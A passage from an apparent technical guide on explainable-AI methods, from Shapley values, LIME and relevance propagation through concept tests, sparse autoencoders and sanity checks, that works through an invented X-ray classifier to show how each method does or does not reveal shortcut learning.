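With baseline (0, 0), the explanation of the severe, untagged case attributes 3 to the disease and nothing to the tag, so it does not show that the classifier diagnoses the disease in every tagged patient. The interventional values show the tag's influence even in this case. Half of the images have a tag, so the lack of one lowers the score by 1.5 compared with the average. Computing the conditional values requires other images with L = 3, and the test set has none.

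The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows this with a model that uses a person's gender, where swapping the codes changes the explanation but not the prediction. Similarly, if the data recorded "no tag" as 1 and "tag" as 0, a baseline of (0, 0) would mean a healthy patient with a tag. For the image with L = 1 and a tag, the tag's attribution would then fall from 3 to 0.

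Conditional values can credit a feature that the model ignores, which is a worse problem for anyone looking for shortcuts. A second classifier, z = 4T − 2, ignores the disease. For a tagged image with L = 1, the conditional method still gives 0.96 to the disease and 1.04 to the tag, because the two usually occur together. The interventional method gives them 0 and 2. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that some versions of the method have this problem. They conclude that having so many versions makes the claim of a unique solution meaningless.

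Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values in almost all cases, because using conditional ones confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because the interventional method runs the model on combinations that never occur, and the model may behave strangely on them. An example would be a chest image from a wall-mounted scanner with the patient lying down. For checking shortcuts, the interventional method seems the better default, because its unusual combinations include the healthy patient with a tag, the case that separates the two features. Conditional values are more useful for finding what an observer can infer from a feature about the likely prediction.

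The label "SHAP" can refer to different versions of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which produces interventional values. The term "interventional" is also ambiguous, since in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) it means filling gaps according to the causal structure of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks anyone who presents Shapley values to name the version.

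For linear models, one average baseline can replace many real ones. For other models, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the correct approach is to compute attributions from each baseline and then average them. For example, suppose we explain f = ab at (1, 1) and the data consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives ½ to each feature and the baseline (1, 1) gives 0, so the average is ¼. Using the average input (½, ½) as the only baseline gives ⅜ instead.

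The tester must also decide which output to explain. The figures above explain the score z. If the output is 1 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", then for the image with L = 1 and T = 1, Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) attribute the whole output to the tag, because the tag alone is enough for a "diseased" output and disease evidence of 1 alone is not.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model near one input with a formula simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. They make many copies with randomly chosen parts deleted or greyed out, and run the model on each copy. Then they look for the linear formula g that minimises

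Σₛ πₓ(s) · (f(s) − g(s))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(s) = exp(−D(x, s)²/σ²)

Each s is an altered copy of the original input x, and D(x, s) is its distance from x. Copies closer to x get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the number of parts in the formula, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation.

In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree model using 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

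Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned to use "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

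LIME can only find features that correspond to the parts it divides an input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls any sepia-toned picture "retro". Greying out patches won't reveal that the model relies on the tone, and it might also miss a model's reliance on the slightly brighter images from one hospital. This form of LIME can also only remove parts that are present. An untagged X-ray has no tag to remove, so the image with L = 3 and T = 0 would again look sound.

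LIME's explanation also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. For the function that levels off at x = 1, a version of LIME that shifts numerical inputs can give different slopes at x = 2. Fitting a line with equal weights to the outputs at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gives a slope of 0, while using 0, 2 and 4 gives 0.25. Both results are valid, but a tester who reports only one should state the neighbourhood's width. It is also useful to repeat the calculation with new random copies, since *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

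### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the amount unit k has to divide.

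In a network with intermediate units h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b) and output h₁ + h₂, the inputs a = 2 and b = 1 give h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and an output of 4. Input a contributes 2 to each unit, while b contributes 1 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. In total, a contributes 4 and b contributes 0, which makes sense because a small change in b raises one unit as much as it lowers the other.

Many users of LRP prefer other rules, partly because the basic one becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and the denominator approaches zero. One alternative passes the score back only along positive contributions. The entire score of 1 at h₂ then goes to a, and the totals become 3 for a and 1 for b. The network and the input haven't changed, but b now appears to matter. An LRP heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

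LRP is related to DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Lundberg and Lee, citing the DeepLIFT paper, describe LRP as the same method with every reference activation set to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object to both methods because two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different attributions, a problem Integrated Gradients avoids. Such differences are a disadvantage when checking which inputs affect the answer, though someone studying how a particular network does its calculation might accept them.

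### Counterfactuals

Attributions leave the tester to work out what would have changed the answer. A counterfactual gives an example directly. The explainer searches for a new input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to the model giving x′ a different answer

where d measures the size of the change. McDermid and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer contrastive explanations, which address why one thing happened rather than another.

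For the tagged image with L = 1, z is 2. Reducing L to 0 only lowers z to 1, so the classifier still predicts "diseased". Removing the tag lowers z to −1 and changes the prediction. Any counterfactual for this image therefore has to remove the tag, which is clear evidence that the classifier relies on it. For the untagged image with L = 3, reducing L to 2 is enough to change the prediction, so the classifier again looks sound.

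The distance measure can determine which feature a counterfactual changes. An untagged patient with disease evidence L = 1 is wrongly classified as "healthy". Adding a tag would correct the prediction, and so would raising L to just above 2. In raw units, adding the tag is a change of 1 and raising L is a change of slightly more than 1, so the search returns the tagged patient. If the search divides each change by the feature's range, the tag still counts as 1 but the change in L counts as only about 0.33, so the search returns a more severe case of the disease. A search for several different counterfactuals would return both.

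Searching for counterfactuals for images needs further restrictions. McDermid and colleagues note that noise a person can't see can change some networks' answers. A search for the smallest change to the pixels may find this noise, and the tester would learn little from it. Explainers can restrict the search to realistic images by using a second network to generate them, but if that network can't generate hospital tags, no counterfactual will add one.

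### Influence functions

Influence functions relate a prediction to the training examples. The direct way to measure an example's effect would be to remove it, train again and compare the predictions, which is too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model:

change in f(x) on removing example i ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's weights, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the error on example i. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which describe how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change.

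A minimal model has one weight θ, which it outputs for every input. When trained on the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 to minimise half the squared error, it outputs their average, 2. For the example with value 5, the error gradient is 2 − 5 = −3, and H is 1. The formula gives a predicted change in output of −3/4 if the 5 is removed. Retraining on 1, 1 and 1 gives an output of 1, a change of −1, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

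For real networks, H is enormous. The pneumonia detector has about seven million weights, so its H would have about 49 trillion entries. Programs approximate H instead of computing it in full, which can change the ranking of examples. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers of large networks often stop training before then.

If the invented classifier diagnoses disease in a healthy patient whose image contains a tag, the most influential training images would probably show diseased patients with tags. Each might still have only a small influence, because if the classifier can learn the same shortcut from 49 images, removing one leaves 48. Looking for what the top-ranked images have in common is therefore more useful than studying their individual influence values.

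### Choosing which predictions to explain

A good explainer won't help if the tester applies it to the wrong images. In the invented test set, ten images chosen at random have an 81% chance of including neither of the two that break the link between tag and disease. Starting with the network's errors is better than choosing images at random. For the healthy patient with a tag, the attributions from baseline (0, 0) are 0 for the disease and 3 for the tag, which is strong evidence that the tag caused the error. For the diseased patient without a tag, the same method gives 1 to the disease and 0 to the tag, which doesn't explain why the score was too low. Only a method that counts the tag's absence, such as interventional Shapley values, shows the reason.

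Borderline cases, where the score is close to the threshold, show which features decide the outcome, but they can mislead if examined alone. In the invented classifier, every tagged image scores at least 1, so the cases closest to 0 are all untagged. The tester should also examine confident, correct predictions, since a shortcut produces mostly correct answers in the ordinary test.

A fixed number of images from each of the four groups would cover these cases better than a random sample. If the tester suspects a particular shortcut, it makes sense to include images with and without it that are otherwise as similar as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME method automatically selects a small set of representative predictions whose explanations don't repeat one another.

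A single input may not be typical even of its own group. *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research* describes a model for which titanium's average SHAP value fell as a material's proportion of titanium rose. But when the researchers varied only the titanium in one material, the predicted outcome rose and then levelled off. They suggest that this material belonged to a subset that behaves differently from most of the data.

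The choice also depends on who will use the explanation. A doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis needs an explanation immediately, so a method that takes ten minutes is too slow. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs one afterwards. Both need an explanation for a particular image, but a developer looking for shortcuts can choose which images to examine. The developer should record how they chose them before seeing any explanations. Otherwise, they may keep the heatmaps that highlight the lungs and dismiss the rest as oddities.

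## Mapping what the whole model has learned

Even well-chosen explanations of individual predictions do not show how often the model behaves the same way on other inputs. Global explainers address this either by combining many local explanations or by examining the units inside the network.

### Averages and curves for tabular data

The simplest global summary is an average of local attributions. With baseline (0, 0), the invented classifier's attributions over the 100 images average 0.5 for the disease and 1.5 for the tag, so the tag counts three times as much. Interventional Shapley values can cancel when averaged. The tag's value is 1.5 in each of the 50 tagged images and −1.5 in each of the 50 untagged ones, so its average is 0. Averaging absolute values instead gives 0.5 for the disease and 1.5 for the tag again.

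An average shows how large a feature's effect is but not its shape. For that, testers often draw a partial dependence plot. For each value v of a feature, a program sets the feature to v in every example, runs the model and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of example i)

For the tag this gives −1.5 at T = 0 and 1.5 at T = 1, a difference of 3, which is correct.

Partial dependence can mislead when inputs are correlated because, like interventional Shapley values, it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose inputs a and b range evenly from 0 to 1 and are always almost equal, and a model computes f = a + 10(a − b)². On real examples the second term is close to zero, so the output rises steadily from about 0 to about 1 as a increases. But the partial dependence plot for a pairs each value of a with every value of b, including a = 0 with b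 = 1, so the curve falls from 3.3 at a = 0 to 1.3 at a = 0.5, then climbs to 4.3 at a = 1.

One remedy, averaging only over examples that really have the value v, mixes in the effects of correlated features. Apley (2016) points this out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* and calls the result a marginal plot. In the invented test set, the average score is 1.94 for images with L = 1 and −1.94 for images with L = 0. Of that 3.88 difference, only 1 comes from the disease evidence and the other 2.88 comes from the tag.

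Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of the outputs themselves:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x | x = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the feature's lowest value to v. In practice, a program cuts the range into short intervals, moves each example from the lower to the upper end of its own interval, averages the changes in the model's output within each interval and adds up the averages. Each example moves only a little, so the combinations of feature values stay realistic. The ALE curve rises by 1, as it should, both for the model with a and b and for the disease evidence in the invented classifier. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) likewise recommends ALE for correlated inputs and partial dependence for independent ones.

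A yes/no feature such as the tag can't change by a small amount, so ALE has to use the same unusual combinations as partial dependence. These combinations are useful for testing shortcuts, as they were with interventional Shapley values.

Both kinds of curve can also hide effects that depend on another feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present in half of the examples, independently of the other. Each feature's partial dependence is then 0.5 whether or not the feature is present, so both features look irrelevant. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a separate line for each example, would show half the lines rising and half falling.

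### Grouping explanations by strategy

These curves work for tables because each column has a meaning. A single pixel of an X-ray may show lung in one image and a tag in another, so a curve for that pixel would tell a tester very little. For images, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts attribution maps into groups:

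1. **Attribution maps.** Compute a map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and shrink the maps to the same small size.
2. **Similarity graph.** Link maps hᵢ and hⱼ with a weight such as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), often keeping only the links between near neighbours.
3. **Spectral embedding.** Put the weights in a matrix S and each map's total weight in a diagonal matrix D, and compute G = I − D⁻¹S. The eigenvectors of G with the smallest eigenvalues supply a few coordinates for each map.
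4. **Clusters.** Group the coordinates with a standard clustering algorithm. The number of eigenvalues close to zero, before a jump to larger ones, suggests how many groups there are.
5. **Human reading.** Look at the images and maps in each group and work out what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of model, not a neural network. Its horse images fell into four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other surroundings in another, and a copyright tag in the remaining two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture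 of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

A neural network for the same task hardly reacted to the removal of the tag, but SpRAy exposed a different shortcut in it. A program had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, as the network required. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

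The maps can show attributions for a deeper layer instead of for input pixels. Delzer and Bender explain that these attributions can separate features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture, which a heatmap would show in the same place.

Rare cases are harder to detect, as the 50 diseased patients in the invented test set show. If we treat each pair of attributions as a map, 49 patients have the map (1, 3) and the untagged patient has (1, 0). With σ = 1, the similarity between the two maps is only exp(−9/2), or 0.011. But D⁻¹ divides each map's links by their total. The untagged map is linked only to tagged maps, and after the division even these weak links add up to 1, like those of any other map. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the next is 1.00, which indicates only one cluster. If five of the 50 patients had been untagged, the second eigenvalue would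 have been 0.11, and with 25 it would have been 0.02, a clear sign of two clusters. These eigenvalues leave out each map's similarity to itself.

The one cluster still reveals the shortcut, because its maps assign a score of 3 to the tag and 1 to the disease, but the tester doesn't learn which patient the classifier fails. Several of the repair methods that Delzer and Bender compared need to know who belongs to such groups, and their comparison also found that SpRAy performed poorly under severe imbalance.

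### Testing for a named concept

Testers who already suspect a feature can ask about it directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for this purpose. The tester collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures in some experiments. The network converts both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate them. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction v. The model's sensitivity to the concept for an input x is

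S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S(x) is above 0.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The examples used to define a concept can also introduce other associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three pictures showed pinstripes.

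In the invented classifier, L and T can stand in for activations. The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere, so S is 1 for the disease direction (1, 0) and 3 for the tag direction (0, 1). Both directions get a TCAV score of 100% because the score depends only on the sign of S. A tester who wants to know which direction matters more also has to report the size of S.

The examples used to fit a direction should come from one class. Suppose a classifier computes z = L − 0.5 and ignores the tag. A tester fits the tag direction by subtracting the average untagged image from the average tagged image in the whole test set. Tagged images have an average L of 0.98 and untagged ones 0.02, so the direction is (0.96, 1). S is then 0.96 for every image, and the TCAV score for the tag is 100% even though the classifier ignores it. If the tester uses only diseased patients, L is 1 with or without a tag, so the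 direction is (0, 1) and S is 0. Delzer and Bender recommend fitting within one class for this reason. In the invented test set, that would leave only one untagged image, so the tester would first need to find more.

Finding the direction with a linear classifier causes another problem. The classifier learns whatever best separates the two sets, which can include cancelling out noise, as the network in the earlier example did by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner. Suppose a concept raises activation a₁ by 1, while unrelated noise moves a₁ and a₂ up and down together. The best separating direction is (1, −1), although the concept affects only a₁. A model that computes a₁ + a₂ responds to the concept, but its gradient is (1, 1), so S is 0.

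Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use a covariance instead of the classifier's weights:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here t is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, so v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Because the noise averages out, the direction in the example becomes (1, 0) and S becomes 1.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on data with concepts they controlled, such as timestamps added to skin images. The covariance-based direction was closer to the true one in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. One dataset contained artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part, so the networks had to use that part. The covariance-based test measured the maximum possible sensitivity in all three networks, while the classifier-based versions measured less in two. The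 classifier's weights were better for the separate task of deciding whether an image contains a concept.

### Finding out what each unit responds to

A concept test covers only the concepts testers think to include. Testers can also start from the network's units and work out what each one responds to. Activation maximisation begins with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase a unit's activation or a class score. For the invented classifier, the highest score comes from L = 3 and T = 1, so the result would be an image of a severely diseased patient with a tag. This would show that the tag contributes to the score, but not that a tag is enough without any disease.

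Images made in this way often look unlike anything in the data. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, therefore select the existing images that activate a unit most. Network dissection also names the unit, by comparing where it is active with objects and textures that people have marked in a large image collection. That takes a lot of hand labelling, and a unit can only receive a label that is in the collection.

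Knowing what activates a unit does not show whether any answer depends on it. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) checks this by passing the score back as LRP does, but only through selected units. In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, input b received a total attribution of 0. CRP would report b's attributions through the two intermediate units separately, as 1 and −1, so a tester would see that b matters to both.

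### Searching a network by text

SemanticLens automates much of this labelling with a second, CLIP-like model, which has learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts with the same meaning close together in feature space. For each unit in the network, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most (30 are enough), crops them to the relevant part with CRP, and averages the second model's representations of the crops. A tester can then type "watermark" and find the units whose averages are closest to the second model's representation of that word. CRP also shows which classes those units influence.

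Dreyer and colleagues searched a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found more than a hundred units related to dogs. Another unit responded to people with dark skin, and the network used it to recognise steel drums. For the class "ox", they found no unit for the Angus or Hereford breeds. Some units that mattered for "ox" matched none of the prepared labels. The researchers inspected these by hand and found units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompanied oxen in the training photographs.

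They then checked 26 other classes. In every one, at least some of the important units responded to something other than the object, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver". A unit can contribute to a score without determining the classification, so the network may still correctly classify a shovel without snow.

In a network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, the units labelled as responding to reddish skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while a unit labelled as responding to rulers counted slightly towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because of labels like these. After the removal, adding a red tint to images without melanoma still cut accuracy on them by more than 20%, so the labelled units can't have been the only way redness affected the answer.

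### Dictionaries of features

Mapping what a network has learned is difficult partly because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry has a single meaning. Training balances rebuilding the activations accurately against keeping the entries' coefficients small and mostly zero.

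Suppose two units encode three concepts, with dictionary entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 1) could be the sum of the first two entries, each with a coefficient of 1, or the third entry with a coefficient of 1.41. The second option has a smaller total coefficient (1.41 rather than 2), so the autoencoder should produce that one. This is right if the image contains the third concept, but wrong if it contains the first two together. Sparse autoencoders are best known from work on language models, but researchers have also trained them on CLIP, and Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens could label the autoencoders' entries in the same way as ordinary units.

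Testers can avoid the network's internal units altogether by defining the dictionary in terms of inputs. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this with a method called DictXAI. They first look for a small set of entries dⱼ that rebuild the input x, by minimising

½ ‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

Whatever the entries fail to capture becomes one extra entry, so the total equals the original input and the prediction doesn't change. Then they attribute the prediction to the entries, for example by subtracting each in turn:

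Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ)

The same dictionary works for any model that takes the same inputs, so it can be used to compare networks with different architectures. The attribution to the extra entry is also worth reporting, since a large value would mean that the model uses something the dictionary lacks.

In one experiment, Schnake and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the main spike of the heartbeat in an electrocardiogram is narrow (at most 85 milliseconds) or wide (at least 105). They used 104,212 recordings and a dictionary of 300,000 wave shapes, and the network was right 95.03% of the time. Averaged over 200 recordings per class, the attributions suggested that the network classified a spike as narrow unless it detected a wide one. If so, noise that obscured the spikes should push its predictions towards "narrow", even though noise is not evidence of a healthy heart. Moderate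 noise did this, but extreme noise reversed the effect. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation, because the prediction about noise could have failed.

Another experiment tested whether dictionary entries can isolate a shortcut. The researchers put a watermark on every training image of the handwritten digit 6, removed the entries that overlapped most with it and trained a new network on the result. They then tested on images where the watermark was equally common for all digits. For each of three kinds of watermark, the best of these networks came within 0.7 percentage points of one trained on clean images. The best results came after removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the entries. The researchers used the watermark's known location to choose which entries to remove, so the experiment shows how well the dictionary separates a shortcut from the digit but doesn't show whether a tester would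 have found the shortcut.

DictXAI needs inputs of a fixed size, and the dictionary may have to grow enormously for larger inputs. A learned dictionary can also contain shapes that are hard to name.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers build classifiers on top of a general-purpose network that someone else trained without task labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that shortcuts are common in these networks too, even without labels to predict. Their explainer, BiLRP, takes two images that a network represents as similar and attributes the similarity to pairs of image regions.

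They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and found that the network represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients similarly largely because of text printed on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The non-COVID images came from two sources, the second of which also supplied all the COVID-19 images. The classifier made no errors on non-COVID images from the first source, but it gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 test images without COVID-19 from the second. This 40% rate is uncertain because the sample is so small.

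Kauffmann and colleagues then changed the images so that suspected shortcuts no longer helped:

| Model | Task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Types of truck | A logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Types of fish | Same | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | Types of fish | Same | 86.2% | 84.2% |
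| D2Neighbors | Factory defects | Smoother resizing of images | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| PatchCore | Factory defects | Same | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores for factory defects are F1 scores. D2Neighbors flags a product as defective if its picture differs from pictures of good products. It relied partly on fine pixel noise, and when a better resizing method removed that noise, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Few people would have considered the change risky, because it improved picture quality.

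The researchers trace these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed text helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of one picture as the same, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both. Explainers can inherit such shortcuts too. SemanticLens uses a CLIP-type model to label units, and if that model relies too heavily on text or faces, its labels may overemphasise them. This still needs checking, because Dreyer and colleagues used a different version of CLIP from the one Kauffmann and colleagues examined.

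### What a global map leaves out

A list of labelled units is most reassuring when it covers nearly everything the model uses, but it often doesn't. Dreyer and colleagues found that many units in an older network, VGG-16, matched neither the valid nor the suspect concepts, partly because single units represented several concepts. The tester should therefore report how much of the total attribution goes to unlabelled units. The shortcuts for "ox" were among these unlabelled units.

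Testing concepts separately can also miss their combined effect. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained no ox but showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. When a picture showed only one of these, the network's "ox" score was almost always lower than for real oxen. When it showed all three, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring answers more than half the time.

Averages hide behaviour that is rare but decisive. Suppose the invented classifier also added 5 to the score whenever an image showed a certain type of pacemaker, which one patient in 1,000 has. The pacemaker's average attribution would be only 0.005, compared with 1.5 for the tag, so it would rank last by average. But the classifier would diagnose the disease in every patient who had one. Ranking features by their largest attribution in any single image would put the pacemaker first, at 5 compared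 with 3 for the tag, if the images included at least one such patient. A random sample of 100 images has about a 90% chance of including no patient with the pacemaker.

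## Testing the explainers before relying on them

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with the network it is meant to explain. Before relying on an explainer, a tester needs evidence that its explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes, whether or not they look plausible. Five checks catch different faults:

| Check | Procedure | Warning sign |
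|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Explain the same inputs after scrambling the weights or the training labels | The explanations hardly change |
| Null model | Repeat the analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism | They give equally strong findings |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove or add the highest-ranked features and run the model | Randomly chosen features move the score as much |
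| Stability | Try other explainers, other random seeds and slightly changed inputs | The conclusion changes |
| Planted shortcut | Train a network on a known shortcut and look for it | The explainer misses it, or shows it in a clean network |

A customer who can only run a supplier's model can do the deletion and stability checks. The other checks require access to the weights or the ability to train new networks.

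### Scrambling the weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the best-known of these checks. What a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that helps find faults should change when the weights do. The test replaces the weights with random values and compares the explanations before and after. It randomises the layers either cumulatively, until the whole network is random, or individually, leaving the other layers as trained.

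Suppose randomizing the weights changes the invented classifier from z = L + 3T − 2 to z = −2L + 0.5T + 1. The gradient changes from (1, 3) to (−2, 0.5), so it passes the test. For a tagged patient with L = 1, an explainer that merely copied the input would give (1, 1) both times and fail. Something similar can happen with images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that a program that traces edges produces a sensible-looking picture of the object without using the network.

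A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks that its explanations differ from the original's. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the explainers in the 2018 study fully passed both tests. For an image of a handwritten zero, most of the explainers produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation among the explainers that failed. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

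Later work showed that some explainers had failed the test because of how it measured change. The 2018 study compared attributions without their signs. If random weights changed the classifier's gradient from (1, 3) to (−1, −3), the explanation would mean the opposite, but this comparison would find no change. Integrated Gradients had failed the test, but it passed when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs.

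A more serious problem concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), which many testers use to compare heatmaps. For two patches A and B with the same average value, it is

SSIM = (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that unrelated noise has a covariance of 0, which brings SSIM close to 0. In this test a low similarity counts as a success, so an explainer that produced fresh noise every time would get an excellent score.

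A faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the network respond to it. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and so preserve part of the calculation when that layer is randomized. Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and the stronger group's random contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution has at most a 3% chance of matching it.

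These effects can reverse a ranking of explainers. On 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly outperformed three gradient-based methods in a deletion test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation depends on the weights, but can't rank the explainers that pass.

Whether an explainer passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing a digit and a shape, with one network trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. An explainer should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Both the ordinary gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check. This version is more useful for finding shortcuts, because the tester knows in advance which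 part of the image each network needs.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two repairs to the original test, both of which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. One averages over several samples to reduce noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. Testers who keep the original version should at least preserve the signs and report more than one similarity measure. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied two kinds of correlation to the same maps, one showed more similarity than the other.

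### Comparing a finding with a null model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations for each sentence. At every layer, they checked whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted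 the sentiment to some extent, although this BERT had learned nothing.

The correlations are easy to correct with a stricter threshold. A hundred independent tests at the 5% level give five false findings on average, and at least one 99.4% of the time. Requiring p < 0.0005 for each test lowers the chance of any false finding to about 5%. The probe is a harder case because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and those words reveal the sentiment. Since the probe can predict sentiment accurately from a random network, its accuracy isn't evidence that training taught the network anything.

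The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B null models, comparison networks known to lack the mechanism in question, and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

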